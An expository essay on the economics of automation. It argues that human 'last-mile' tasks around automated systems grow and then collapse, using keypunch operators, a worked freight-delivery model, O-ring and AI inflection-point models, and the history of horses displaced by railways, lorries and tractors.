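# Last-Mile Tasks as Early Signs of When Automation Replaces Workers

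## Human work at the edges of automated systems

When a machine takes over the central step of a process, people usually still do the work around it. They feed the machine, carry away its output, fit that output to the next step and check the result. Writers on automation often call this work the "last mile", a phrase from telephone and delivery networks, where the final stretch to each customer tends to cost the most. Demand for last-mile work can grow for decades as the machine spreads, then collapse when a later machine does that work too.

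Data entry jobs in the United States multiplied as offices adopted computers, then declined. The computers that offices bought in the 1950s and 1960s could add up a payroll but could not read a time sheet, so keypunch operators typed the figures onto punched cards. Employers regarded this as clerical work and gave it mostly to women, according to the Computer History Museum's *Data entry*. Hunt and Hunt (1986), in *Clerical Employment and Technological Change*, adjusted successive US censuses to a common definition and counted 75,091 keypunch operators in 1950, 169,000 in 1960, 290,119 in 1970 and 382,118 in 1980. Data entry keyers succeeded them, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' yearly series *Employed full time* shows 514,000 full-time keyers in 2000 and 180,000 in 2025. In *Fastest declining occupations*, the Bureau projects that another quarter of the jobs will disappear by 2035. The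 census and the later series define the occupation differently, so the peak could lie anywhere from 1980 to 2000.

Jobs running the core machines declined sooner. Before computers, offices sorted and counted punched cards on tabulating machines. Hunt and Hunt found that the number of tabulating machine operators nearly tripled during the 1950s, then fell by almost 90 per cent by 1980. The switch to computers did not harm the women who punched the cards, because computers needed punched cards too.

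### Tasks and jobs

In the task model of production, making a good or service involves many tasks, and a firm gives each one to whichever worker or machine does it most cheaply. *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) uses the example of a smartphone, whose tasks include designing it, making the chip and battery, assembling the parts, checking quality, managing stock, and advertising, shipping and selling the phone. Robots may do the assembly while people do much of the rest. In older models, technology raised the output of a whole class of workers at once, and in the standard versions even advances that favoured skilled workers always raised the real wages of less skilled workers. That result no longer holds once machines can take over tasks from particular groups of workers.

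Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, treats workers and machines as perfect substitutes within a task, so a firm uses whichever costs less per unit. If a worker earns *w* an hour and completes *a* units in that time, each unit costs *w/a*. If a dollar's worth of equipment completes *b* units, each unit costs *1/b*, and the firm automates the task when *1/b* is less than *w/a*. For example, a clerk who earns $30 an hour and checks ten invoices in that time costs $3 an invoice, so the firm automates the task if software can do the same check for 50 cents. Before such software exists, *b* is zero, and no wage is high enough to make the firm automate. Restrepo describes automation as a jump in *b* from zero to a level at which the machine costs less per unit than the worker.

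Automation removes some workers from the production process, which economists call the displacement effect. It also makes the product cheaper, and the extra output raises demand for the tasks that people still do, which is the productivity effect. The net effect on demand for labor depends a good deal on how much money the machine saves. Some machines are just cheap enough to replace people but save too little to lower prices much; Acemoglu and Restrepo call these "so-so" technologies.

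Technology can also create new tasks, such as punching cards for computers. Acemoglu and colleagues estimated how losing and gaining tasks affected 500 groups of US workers between 1980 and 2016. When a group lost 10 per cent of its tasks to automation, its wages fell 12 per cent relative to other groups, and its hours worked per person fell 8.2 per cent. A 10 per cent gain in new tasks was associated with relative wages 8.5 per cent higher and hours 26 per cent higher. Because these estimates compare groups, they leave out any benefit that cheaper goods brought to all of them.

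A job is a set of tasks that one person does, and some of those tasks can continue after the job disappears. In its *Computer Manpower Outlook* (1974), the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected data terminals to reduce the need for keypunch operators, and expected salesclerks and airline ticket agents to start using computers in their own work. Where that happens, the job of keypunch operator disappears, and people in other jobs each do some of the data entry. A job can also remain after a machine becomes able to do its main task. Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, examined why the American telephone company AT&T took nearly a century to automate call switching, and found that the operators' work interlocked with nearly every other activity in the business. Tasks that stay together in one job because splitting them would cost too much form a *job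 bundle*.

Partial automation may leave workers with an odd mix of tasks. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) studied the control rooms of industrial plants, where designers had tried to eliminate the human operator. Operators kept an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. They watched equipment that seldom failed and took over when it did, with skills that had decayed from lack of use.

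### Complements, substitutes and the flip

A *last-mile task* is work that people still do at the edge of a system with an automated core, such as punching cards for a computer. A *bottleneck* is the step that limits how much the whole process can produce. Messenger boys could be the bottleneck in the telegraph network. The Mercurians' *Information Networks and Urban Spaces* recounts how their pace through the city limited the speed of a telegram, however fast the wire. A last-mile task is often a bottleneck, but not always. If a telegraph office has idle messengers because there are too few telegrams, adding another messenger would not speed up delivery.

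A machine is a *complement* to a kind of labour when its spread raises demand for that labour, as the early computer did for keypunch operators. It is a *substitute* when its spread lowers demand. In *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, Autor (2015) gives the example of the excavator, which substitutes for a construction worker who is expert with a shovel but cannot drive an excavator. Both definitions concern total demand, so a machine that halves the hours of that labour needed per unit is still a complement if sales more than double.

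Whether sales grow enough to offset the labour saved by automation depends largely on the *price elasticity of demand*, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. Demand for food is the standard example of a weak response to price. Farm productivity rose enormously over the twentieth century, but households spent a shrinking share of their income on food, and agriculture fell from 41 per cent of the US workforce in 1900 to 2 per cent in 2000. By contrast, Autor points out that better technology has increased the share of income spent on health care.

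A *general substitute* is a machine that can do nearly all the tasks of a kind of worker, including those that earlier machines left over. The motor lorry was a general substitute for the draught horse, which railways had kept busy carting goods to and from stations. *The flip* is the point at which further automation starts to lower demand for a kind of labour after previously raising it. Judging by employment, the flip for American data entry came sometime between 1980 and 2000.

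### Three outcomes that are easily confused

Arguments about automation and jobs tend to mix up the number of people who do the edge task, the number who work in the industry, and what happens to the people who were doing the task. These can move in different directions. The Bureau forecast in 1974 that the number of keypunch operators would fall from 300,000 to 235,000 over the 1970s, while computer occupations as a whole would grow from 765,000 to almost a million. Hunt and Hunt's census figures show that the number of stenographers fell from 429,424 in 1950 to 91,593 in 1980. Over the same thirty years, the number of secretaries quadrupled to about 4 million, and all clerical employment grew from 6.9 million to 19.1 million.

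Job growth at a single company is even weaker evidence about employment across the economy. Restrepo reviews studies in which firms that adopt automation add staff relative to their competitors, and explains that the task model predicts this whether or not total employment rises. Automation lowers the adopter's costs and it sells more, but some of those sales may come from rivals who then shed workers.

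*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) follows young women in American cities as telephone exchanges were automated. Most operator jobs disappeared, but later cohorts of young women found work at about the same rate as earlier ones, in clerical and service jobs. However, a decade after automation, women who had been operators were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations or no longer working. Even before automation starts replacing workers, growing demand for their work need not raise pay, because it can attract new workers. Autor cites research on American estate agents in which new entrants cancelled the entire gain in average earnings that rising house prices would otherwise have brought.

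The flip is a change in demand for the edge task alone, so it can happen while the industry is still hiring. An early warning would most help the people already doing the work.

### What a useful warning would look like

Can the state of the tasks left to people at the edges of an automated system be used to predict when automation will replace workers? This question has become practical again with the spread of AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human direction. People now specify what the agents should do, review and integrate what they produce, and are responsible for the result. Anyone building a career on that work has reason to care how long it will last.

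A *leading indicator* is a quantity that changes before employment falls and that observers can see changing at the time. Its *lead time*, the gap between the signal and the fall in employment, has to be long enough for workers to retrain or for a government to respond. The indicator also has to give few false alarms, since people will soon ignore a signal that goes off every few years.

Employment in the edge task itself is a poor early sign that automation is about to replace workers. Hunt and Hunt ran into problems with such data in 1986. Clerical supervisors appeared to have grown by 165 per cent in a decade, but census officials had just redrawn the occupational categories, and a survey with steadier definitions put the growth at 35 per cent over nearly the same span. Clerical employment then fell in 1982, which was almost unheard of, but the economy was in its deepest recession since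 the 1930s and nobody could say how much of the fall was due to office machines. After working through thirty years of figures, Hunt and Hunt concluded that aggregate data could identify the effect of technology only in occupations that were truly declining, and by then the shift from helping workers to replacing them has already happened.

Forecasting directly from the technology has its own problems, as the Bureau's 1974 forecast shows. Its staff interviewed seven leading computer manufacturers, visited companies that used computers, and concluded that new data entry equipment would cut the number of keypunch operators by about a fifth by 1980. By the census count, the number rose by almost a third, so the forecast was a false alarm. Hunt and Hunt also tabulate the Current Population Survey, a smaller household survey, which has 284,000 operators in 1972 and 271,000 in 1980. By those figures,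 the Bureau was roughly right that the number would fall but wrong about how fast, though Hunt and Hunt caution that sampling noise makes single years of the survey unreliable. By either count, the Bureau's explanation of how operators would be replaced was sensible, but its date was too early, possibly by decades.

### Two readings of growing edge work

Rapid growth in edge work can be read as a sign that people remain necessary. Autor argues that most processes need all their inputs, so improving some of them makes the rest more valuable. He borrows the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this model, any weak link can ruin the whole product, so making the other links reliable raises the value of making the last one, often a person, reliable too. The anthropologist Mary Gray, quoted by the Council on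 Foreign Relations, holds that every technological development creates new needs for human insight. She calls this the paradox of automation's last mile. The Social Media Collective's *The paradox of automation's "last mile"* (2015) applies the idea to crowdworkers, who answer requests for help that programmers send out through software. In its account, innovations in automation depend completely on human labour.

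Growth in an edge task can also be read as a sign that the task will be automated next. The Bureau reasoned in 1974 that because hardware prices were falling while staff costs rose, computer makers had a strong incentive to build machines that did the work of computer personnel. Each additional operator made it more worthwhile to invent a replacement. Edge workers may even help bring this about. Karen Hao, writing about Gray's research with the computer scientist Siddharth Suri, describes invisible labourers who train algorithms until they have automated their own jobs.

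Whether an edge task will be automated depends largely on why people still do it. Bainbridge's operators had such tasks because designers could not yet automate them, and designers may later be able to. She also expected people to keep a substantial role for reasons other than efficiency, for instance where automation would cost more than the product justified, or where the public would not accept a dangerous system without a human in it. Growth in the work weakens the cost reason, because designers can spread the expense over more units, but it does not reduce public opposition.

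Data entry fits the hopeful reading until at least 1980 and the other reading after 2000. Headcount could not have been used to distinguish them in between, because both predict rising employment until automation starts replacing workers. They differ over whether something else about the edge task, such as its cost, its error rate or the reason people still do it, starts to change before then.

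## Why demand for the remaining human task grows and then collapses

A hypothetical freight business shows how edge work can grow for a long time and then suddenly end. Moving a tonne of goods takes 10 hours of haulage between towns and 2 hours of local delivery. Hauliers and delivery workers both earn 10 an hour, so a tonne costs 120. Competition keeps the price at cost. At that price customers buy 100 tonnes, which gives hauliers 1,000 hours of work and delivery workers 200.

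### The growth phase

Now a machine takes over the haulage between depots at 10 a tonne. People still make the deliveries at 20 a tonne, so the price falls from 120 to 30. How much more freight customers buy depends on the price elasticity of demand. If the elasticity is the same at every price, cutting the price to a quarter multiplies sales by 4 raised to the power of the elasticity. Sales therefore grow eightfold if the elasticity is 1.5 but only double if it is 0.5.

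| | Elasticity | Tonnes sold | Delivery hours | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the haulage machine | any | 100 | 200 | 1,200 |
| After | 0.5 | 200 | 400 | 400 |
| After | 1 | 400 | 800 | 800 |
| After | about 1.29 | 600 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| After | 1.5 | 800 | 1,600 | 1,600 |

Delivery work grows in every case, because each tonne still takes 2 hours to deliver and any extra demand from the lower price adds hours. Total work falls unless the elasticity is at least about 1.29, because extra deliveries have to replace the 1,000 hours that hauliers lost. At an elasticity of 0.5, delivery work doubles, but the industry's total work falls by two-thirds.

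James Bessen's *AI and Jobs* (2018) derives a break-even elasticity of 1 because labour is the only cost in its model, so the price falls in the same proportion as the hours needed per unit. In the freight example, hours per tonne fall to a sixth, but the price falls only to a quarter because customers also pay for the machine. If the machine cost nothing, the price would fall to a sixth, or 20, and the break-even elasticity would also be 1.

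Cheaper haulage can raise delivery work only so far. Once haulage is free, the price is 20 and, at an elasticity of 1.5, delivery work reaches about 2,940 hours. Further growth has to come from cheaper delivery, which usually means fewer hours per tonne. Suppose haulage still costs 10 and a powered trolley cuts delivery time from 2 hours per tonne to 1. The price falls from 30 to 20 and sales rise from 800 to about 1,470 tonnes, but delivery hours fall from 1,600 to about 1,470. Delivery workers lose work at the same elasticity that multiplied their work by eight when the machine took over haulage. A small time saving increases a task's hours only if the elasticity exceeds 1 divided by the task's share of the price. Delivery is two-thirds of the price, so the break-even elasticity is 1.5. For a saving as large as the trolley's, it is about 1.7.

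The elasticity may also fall as the product gets cheaper. In Bessen's model, people have many possible uses for cloth, and they value a first set of clothes much more than draperies. While cloth is expensive, each price cut makes many more uses affordable. Once it is cheap, people already have cloth for nearly everything they want, so another price cut sells little more. For several common distributions of these values, the elasticity is above 1 at high prices and below 1 at low ones. Employment then rises and later falls as productivity improves, which fits Bessen's estimates for cotton, steel and cars.

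Saturation alone would not end delivery work in the freight example, though. If demand for freight stops growing, tonnage stays constant and each tonne still takes 2 hours to deliver, so delivery work levels off. It falls only if delivery itself changes. Bessen's model leaves out machines that replace labour completely, which he considers rare, so it explains a long decline better than a sudden one.

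The table also assumes that any number of people will deliver goods for 10 an hour. If only 800 hours of delivery labour were available, however high the wage, the business could deliver just 400 tonnes. At an elasticity of 1.5, customers would pay about 47.60 a tonne for that amount, which would leave about 18.80 an hour for the delivery worker after the cost of the machine. Growth in demand would then raise pay as well as employment, and pay would have further to fall later.

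Another assumption is that automation does not affect customers' incomes. This is reasonable for one small industry but less so when many automate at once, because displaced workers are also customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model firms that each keep all the savings from automating but bear only a fraction of the lost sales, while the rest falls on rivals. As a result, the firms automate more than is good for workers or even for owners as a group. If lost wages reduce spending on freight, delivery work grows less than the table shows.

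### The wage cap

Suppose engineers next build a delivery machine that costs 19 a tonne, compared with 20 for a person. The machine limits pay before it removes any jobs. Delivering a tonne takes a person 2 hours, so no employer will pay more than 9.50 an hour for it. The price to customers falls to 29 whether or not workers accept that wage. If they accept it, they keep all the work, and because sales rise by about 5 per cent, delivery work grows from 1,600 hours to about 1,680. If they refuse because they can earn 10 an hour elsewhere, the business buys machines and delivery work falls to zero.

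How much warning workers get from falling pay depends on what they could earn elsewhere. Suppose the machine's cost falls by 10 per cent a year and delivery workers could earn only 8 an hour in other jobs. They will stay until the machine costs less than 16 a tonne, so their pay will fall for about two years before their jobs go. Workers who could earn 10 elsewhere get no warning, because they leave as soon as the cap on their pay drops below what they already earn. Occupations whose workers have the best alternatives may therefore collapse most abruptly, although those workers lose less when their jobs go.

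The economy-wide model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) has the same cap. Workers who are perfect substitutes for AI earn a wage equal to the price of AI, adjusted for efficiency, so their pay falls as AI becomes more productive. Some of them also help produce the AI, but this adds too little demand for their labor to offset the work they lose elsewhere.

Workers may refuse the cap even without a better offer. Joshua Gans (2026), in *Replaceable but Employed*, models workers who find their work less meaningful once a machine could do it. If wages adjust fully, employers have to pay more to make up for the loss, which can make automation more likely. In the freight example, a machine that costs 21 a tonne would not replace a person who costs 20. But if delivery workers wanted 11 an hour to keep doing a job that everyone knew a machine could do, a person would cost 22 and the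 machine would be cheaper. Gans points out that a developer can therefore profit from demonstrating a machine publicly before licensing it.

A machine that is only slightly cheaper than the workers it replaces brings little benefit to anyone else. In the freight example, delivery workers lose 1,600 hours of work and customers save only 1 on a price of 30. A machine that delivered for 2 a tonne would eliminate the same jobs but cut the price to 12. At an elasticity of 1.5, sales would nearly quadruple, creating more work for people who pack, insure or sell the goods. *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, similarly argues that automation could be good for workers, but only if it vastly outperforms them.

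The cap assumes that the machine and the person are interchangeable. If some customers will pay extra for a human at the door, those deliveries can pay more than 9.50 an hour. The cap also assumes that employers can get as many machines as they want at 19 a tonne. While machines are scarce or slow to install, people can keep earning more than the cap. Under a legal minimum wage of 10, workers would lose their jobs because they could not accept the lower pay that would have kept them employed.

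### How differing costs turn a cliff into a slope

So far the example has assumed that the delivery machine costs the same everywhere, so all the jobs disappear at once. In practice, a machine that works well on a wide street or at a loading bay may work poorly on a farm track or a flight of stairs. Suppose the 800 tonnes are split evenly among eight routes, where the machine costs 19, 21, 23 and so on up to 33 a tonne, and that delivery workers will not accept less than 10 an hour. Machines take over only the cheapest route, and delivery workers lose 200 of their 1,600 hours. If the machine's cost then falls by 2 a tonne each year on every route, machines take over one more route each year, and the last delivery workers leave in the seventh year.

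How long the decline lasts depends on how much costs differ between routes and how quickly they fall. Here costs differ by 14 and fall by 2 a year. If they fell by 14 in a single year, every route would switch that year and demand would again drop suddenly.

Cheaper haulage can hide the start of such a decline. Suppose haulage falls from 10 to 5 a tonne just as the first route switches to delivery machines. On the other seven routes the price falls from 30 to 25, and at an elasticity of 1.5 delivery work there grows from 1,400 hours to about 1,840. Total delivery employment therefore rises by 15 per cent in the year that machines start to replace delivery workers, and the loss is visible only in the figures for the easiest route.

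*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) estimates this sort of variation for computer vision, software that interprets images. In one group of occupations that mostly involve simple visual inspection, full automation was worthwhile for more than 90 per cent of the work the software could do. For zoologists, full automation was not worthwhile at all, because the models would cost too much to develop and people would still have to interpret the results. Partial automation was the best option for them.

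Differing costs make the decline gradual only if each route can switch independently. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) shows how competition between whole firms can make the decline sudden again. In its model, competence raises a firm's output per worker at any size, while coordination determines how output per worker changes as the firm grows. An illustrative formula in the paper puts a firm's best size at 1.75/(1 − *c*) − 1, where *c* is its average level of coordination. That gives 6 workers when *c* is 0.75, about 17 at 0.9 and 174 at 0.99. When *c* is 1 or more, output per worker always rises with size, so there is no best size.

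In the model by Imas and colleagues, a small improvement in how well AI agents coordinate can take them from modest teams to firms far larger than any human one. People lose jobs gradually when AI replaces them inside firms that mix humans and AI, and suddenly when all-AI firms drive human firms out of the market. Imas and colleagues present these outcomes as consequences of their assumptions, not as forecasts, and they judge that AI agents still coordinate poorly. Even so, someone tracking the slow spread of AI inside existing firms could miss job losses that start with a new competitor.

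### O-ring automation

In the freight example, automating haulage has no effect on how well people deliver. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) drop that assumption in *O-Ring Automation*, which applies Kremer's O-ring model of weak links to the tasks in one person's job.

A job has *n* tasks, and a worker has *h* hours to divide among them. The quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it, and the job's output is the product of the task qualities. Output is highest when the worker divides the time evenly, so each task gets *h/n* hours. If machines take over *k* of the tasks, each remaining task gets *h/(n − k)* hours and the worker does it better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

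Suppose a worker has 8 hours to divide among four tasks, each hour adds 1 to a task's quality, and output is the product of the four qualities. Each task gets 2 hours and reaches a quality of 2, so output is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. A machine then takes over one task and does it as well as the worker did. The other three tasks now get 2 hours 40 minutes each, which raises their quality to about 2.67 and output to about 38. Output would have risen even if the machine's quality had been as low as 0.85, less than half of the worker's. Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that a machine somewhat worse than the worker can still raise output because the worker does everything else better.

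Firms may adopt these machines in jumps even though quality improves smoothly. Suppose each unit of output sells for 1 and each machine costs 20 to rent. At a machine quality of 1.8, the firm would earn 16 with no machines, 14.1 after rent with one, and 11.8 with two, so it rents none. At a quality of 1.88, it would earn 15.7 after rent with one machine and 16.6 with two, so it rents two. The firm skips the one-machine stage because each machine frees time that makes the other more valuable.

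MIT Sloan's *How will AI automation hit* reports MIT researchers' finding that AI is improving broadly across many workplace tasks rather than in sudden shocks, which gives companies and workers time to prepare. But if jobs are like those in the O-ring model, steady improvement can lead to sudden adoption. Workers would then have time to prepare only if they tracked the machines' quality instead of waiting for firms to use them.

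Labour income can rise under partial automation because the worker's remaining tasks multiply the value of the machines' work. As machine quality rises further in the same example, the worker ends up spending all 8 hours on one last task, at a quality of 8. The most the firm would pay to keep the worker is the difference between its earnings with the worker on that task and its earnings with machines on all four tasks.

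| Machine quality | Income after rent, worker on last task | Income after rent, machines only | Most the firm would pay the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 156 | 1 | 155 |
| 4 | 452 | 176 | 276 |
| 5 | 940 | 545 | 395 |
| 6 | 1,668 | 1,216 | 452 |
| 7 | 2,684 | 2,321 | 363 |
| 8 | 4,036 | 4,016 | 20 |

The worker's value to the firm nearly triples as machine quality rises from 3 to 6, then almost disappears between 7 and 8. At a quality of 8, the machine does the last task as well as a worker who spends the full day on it, so the firm will pay the worker no more than the 20 it costs to rent another machine. This is the same wage cap as before, but it takes effect at a much higher machine quality because a worker with only one task is four times as good at it.

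These amounts are the most the firm would pay, and actual pay depends on bargaining and on how many other people could do the task. So in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans is cautious about pay once full automation becomes credible. The worker may be contributing more, but the firm's alternative to the worker is also improving.

The O-ring result depends on workers doing the remaining task better when they have more time for it. A lawyer who can spend longer on strategy probably does, but a manager whose last task is to sign a form does not. The example also assumes that the firm can sell any amount of output at a price of 1 per unit. If customers want only slightly more output than before, the focus mechanism can make each worker more valuable while leaving only a few of them employed.

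The model also keeps the boundaries of the job fixed, though Gans notes that firms can redraw them. A hospital whose software reads scans might have radiologists spend more time consulting with other doctors, or assign consulting and monitoring the software to two different people. A redrawn job may be split up earlier or later than the original would have been, depending on how much it costs to separate the remaining tasks.

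Demand for workers can collapse late because jobs have several essential tasks. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), machines fill a job only when they can do all of its core tasks. If they can do a share β of all tasks, the chance that they can do a whole job with τ core tasks is β^τ. With ten core tasks, machines that can do half of all tasks can fill about one job in a thousand. They can fill 35 per cent of jobs when they can do 90 per cent of tasks, and 90 per cent of jobs when they can do 99 per cent. In this model, the average income from the jobs that people keep can hold up while total labour income collapses, because every remaining job, unlike the delivery worker's job in the freight example, includes something that machines cannot do. High pay among the remaining workers is therefore weak evidence that their occupation is safe.

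### The inflection point

In the freight example, one machine helps delivery workers and a later one replaces them. In *AI and Jobs*, Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023) model a single technology that does both at once, to explain why the release of ChatGPT appeared to help some freelancers and hurt others. A translator can use AI to finish a job more quickly, but clients can use it too, and some will stop hiring translators.

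In the model, *n* workers sell the same service, and AI can complete a share *a* of its tasks. A job costs a worker *c* without AI and (1 − *a*)*c* with it. Clients will pay at most *S(a)*, which Qiao and colleagues call the market potential, for the first job on the market, and less for each further one. *S(a)* falls as AI improves, because more clients use AI instead of a person. Each worker decides how many jobs to take on, given how many the others take on, which economists call Cournot competition. In equilibrium, each worker does a number of jobs proportional to the gap between the market potential and the cost of a job, *S(a)* − (1 − *a*)*c*.

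A small improvement in AI therefore helps workers if it cuts their costs by more than it cuts the market potential. Qiao and colleagues assume that the market potential falls slowly at first and then faster, because clients learn from one another and software firms build specialised tools. The two effects are then equal at exactly one point, which they call the inflection point. Improvements in AI increase workers' jobs and profit up to that point and reduce them afterwards.

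To illustrate the pattern, suppose there are nine workers, a job costs 60 without AI, the market potential is 100 − 90*a*², and each extra job on the market lowers the price by 1.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Market potential | Cost per job | Price per job | Jobs per worker | Profit per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 | 64 | 4 | 16 |
| 1/3 | 90 | 40 | 45 | 5 | 25 |
| 2/3 | 60 | 20 | 24 | 4 | 16 |
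| 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The inflection point comes when AI can do a third of the tasks. Profit rises until then, so it gives no early warning, but each further improvement in AI adds less to it. Early improvements cut costs and barely reduce the market potential, but close to the inflection point the lost potential almost cancels the benefit of lower costs. Workers who notice that each new AI release helps them less than the last one have some reason to think that the point is near, provided the releases are of similar size. A single large advance could carry AI past the point without any slowdown first. The price per job falls both before and after the point, so it does not show which side an occupation is on.

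The model has only one inflection point, with no recovery after it, because it assumes that clients leave at an accelerating rate. Suppose instead that some clients will never switch, perhaps because they want a person they can hold responsible. Once all the others have gone, the market potential stops falling, and each further improvement in AI lowers the remaining workers' costs without losing them any clients. Those workers would start to gain again, though the occupation might by then be much smaller. Qiao and colleagues rule this case out by requiring that the market potential is falling faster than costs when AI can do everything.

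The model also has a fixed number of workers. If the early profits attract newcomers, as rising house prices drew people into estate agency, existing workers may gain little before the inflection point and could still lose work after it.

Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that their model makes no quantitative predictions, which limits its practical value. To locate the inflection point for translators, someone would need to measure what share of the work AI can do and how quickly clients are leaving because of it. The rate at which clients leave is hard to measure before they have gone.

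## Horses, railways and motor lorries

Transport horses in Britain went through the same two stages as the delivery workers in the hypothetical freight business. From the 1830s, railways took over the long hauls, and Britain came to need several times as many horses for the short ones. In the twentieth century, motor vehicles took over the short hauls too, and most of the horses' work disappeared.

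### Coaches, stations and the price of a horse

Where a railway ran alongside a coach road, horses lost their work almost at once. Twenty-nine coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, the year the railway between them opened. By early 1831 there were four, and two years later only one. *A horse-drawn society?* (2008), a history blog post that draws on the work of the historian F. M. L. Thompson, reports that one leading coach owner called the effect "annihilation". Doncaster, an important staging post, had 258 horses in 1839. In 1845, five years after the railway arrived, it had 60, and property there had lost at least a quarter of its value.

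Roads that led to a station had a different history, because trains could take goods and people only as far as the platform. Thompson compared railways without carts and carriages to stranded whales. In April 1839 a coach owner named Sherman correctly predicted that the omnibuses and cabs then filling the streets would use at least as many horses as ever. In Britain, horses in commercial passenger transport rose from 103,000 in 1851 to 464,000 in 1901, and horses pulling freight rose from 161,000 to 702,000, so the total more than quadrupled. There were 832,000 freight horses by 1911. The number of people who worked with horses grew too, and until after 1891 Britain had more than twice as many road transport workers as railwaymen.

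Railways do not explain all of this growth. Mom (1997), in *Das ‚Scheitern‘ des frühen Elektromobils (1895-1925)*, a study of why early electric vehicles failed, points out that demand for transport was rising before the railways came, and that city traffic generally grew faster than rail traffic. London had 11,000 horses in 1800 and 200,000 in 1900, according to The Victorian Web, and many of them must have pulled omnibuses and carriages on trips unconnected with trains. There was also plenty of unmet demand, since a London survey of 1854 found that about 400,000 of some 624,000 people travelling to work went on foot. The quadrupling is therefore an upper limit on what the railways added.

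Railway companies had to pay more for horses as demand grew. The London and South Western paid £44 10s for a horse in 1867 and £54 17s for the same type in 1872, a rise of 23 per cent. One company's purchases are weak evidence, but the rise fits the freight example, in which pay goes up when edge labour is scarce. Unlike higher wages, which go to the workers themselves, the higher prices went to breeders and dealers. They also made any machine that could replace a horse more attractive.

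At their peak in 1913 the railways owned 27,826 horses for cartage and shunting, according to Jane Badger Books' *The Saving of the Railway Horse*. That was equivalent to about 3 per cent of the horses pulling freight in Britain two years earlier. Other firms did most of the haulage around the railways, so the number of horses the railways owned would have been a poor measure of it.

### What the motor lorry could do

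A locomotive could not leave its rails, so each new line created more places where somebody had to load a cart. Motor vehicles used the same streets as horses and stopped at the same doors, so once they were cheap and reliable enough, they could finish the trip without horses.

Replacing horses took longer than its first backers expected. Electric trams replaced the horses that pulled trams and omnibuses, but Mom finds that horse-drawn freight and private carriages grew quickly in the last quarter of the nineteenth century. Between 1896 and 1900, companies in London, Paris and several American cities tried to replace horse cabs with electric ones, but all of them failed because the lead plates in the batteries could not withstand the paving and constant use. Anyone judging by these trials would have expected cabs to keep using horses.

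Whether a horse or a lorry was cheaper depended on how far apart the stops were. Suppose a horse, wagon and driver cost 1 an hour and travel at 4 miles an hour, while a lorry and driver cost 2 an hour and travel at 12. A mile costs 0.25 by horse and about 0.17 by lorry. But a five-minute stop costs about 0.08 with the horse and 0.17 with the lorry, because the lorry and driver cost twice as much per hour even when standing still. The two cost the same when the stops are a mile apart, and the lorry is cheaper only when they are farther apart than that.

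Modest improvements in the lorry then make it cheaper than the horse on many more routes. If the lorry's cost falls by a quarter, to 1.50 an hour, the break-even distance drops from a mile to a third of a mile. Halving the time spent at each stop halves the break-even distance. If the lorry's cost falls to 1 an hour, the horse is no longer cheaper on any route.

By 1911, American firms were trying to shorten lorries' stops. Scientific American's *The Versatile Motor Truck*, published that August, describes department stores that packed parcels into a crate the size of the lorry's body while the lorry was out, then swapped crates when it returned. Loading by hand took one to three hours, and the swap let a lorry cover two or three times the distance in a day. Timber yards rolled a whole load from a horse wagon onto a lorry in a few minutes. Horses still did the last-mile task of pulling wagons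 between the stacks of timber, but one team could serve about twenty wagons, so the yards needed few horses.

Speed mattered as well as cost, because a route had to be finished in a day. At one New York store, a single driver with a motor wagon covered a route of more than sixty miles and about a hundred stops every day. A horse travelling at 4 miles an hour would have needed at least 15 hours for the distance alone. According to the magazine, horses could not have kept up the pace even with two changes of team. The New York Edison Company had already replaced its horses throughout Manhattan with eighty electric vehicles.

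Horses were hardest to replace on routes with very frequent stops, such as milk rounds. GreenTransportation.info's *The Electric Vehicle Hand-Book*, a trade manual that favoured electric vehicles, argued that electric vehicles were better even there, because the driver could ride between houses instead of walking beside the horse. It put the saving at 2 to 3 per cent of a milk dealer's business. That is a small advantage for an advocate to claim, and it is consistent with horses losing the long suburban routes first and the doorstep rounds last.

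The final decline of horses in American cities was quick. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, cite government estimates that the number of horses off the farm fell by 38% between 1910 and 1920, from 3.45 million to 2.13 million, and then by 82% in the next five years, to 380,000.

On Britain's railways the decline was much more gradual. The companies still had 9,077 horses in 1945, about a third of the 1913 figure. Petrol rationing had slowed mechanisation during the Second World War, but it sped up again afterwards. The last railway horse, Charlie, retired from Newmarket station in 1967. His job was shunting, moving wagons a few yards at a time.

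### The tractor's move from ploughing to general work

Engines had to take over the horse's tasks on American farms one at a time. The petrol tractors of the 1900s were huge and could plough, harrow and drive a threshing belt, but they could not weed between rows of growing maize or power a machine towed behind them. Farmers who bought one still needed horses. In a 1915 sales booklet, the manufacturer International Harvester assured farmers that they would always have to keep some horses for the light jobs, according to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an essay that draws lessons about human work from horses.

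Olmstead and Rhode trace how tractors took over those jobs. The first small and agile tractor appeared in 1913. The Farmall, introduced in 1924, was the first tractor that could cultivate among row crops, and one of the first with a shaft that passed engine power to the implement behind. Rubber tyres followed in 1932 and let tractors haul loads on the road. General-purpose models made up 38 per cent of tractor sales in 1935 and 85 per cent in 1940. By the early 1940s most farms no longer needed horses for any work.

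Ownership took longer to change, as the percentages of farms in each group show:

| Farms with | 1940 | 1945 | 1950 | 1954 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horses or mules, no tractor | 53.0 | 38.8 | 30.5 | 17.4 |
| Both | 18.6 | 25.0 | 23.7 | 20.4 |
| Tractor, no horses or mules | 4.5 | 9.5 | 23.2 | 37.6 |
| Neither | 23.9 | 26.8 | 22.6 | 24.7 |

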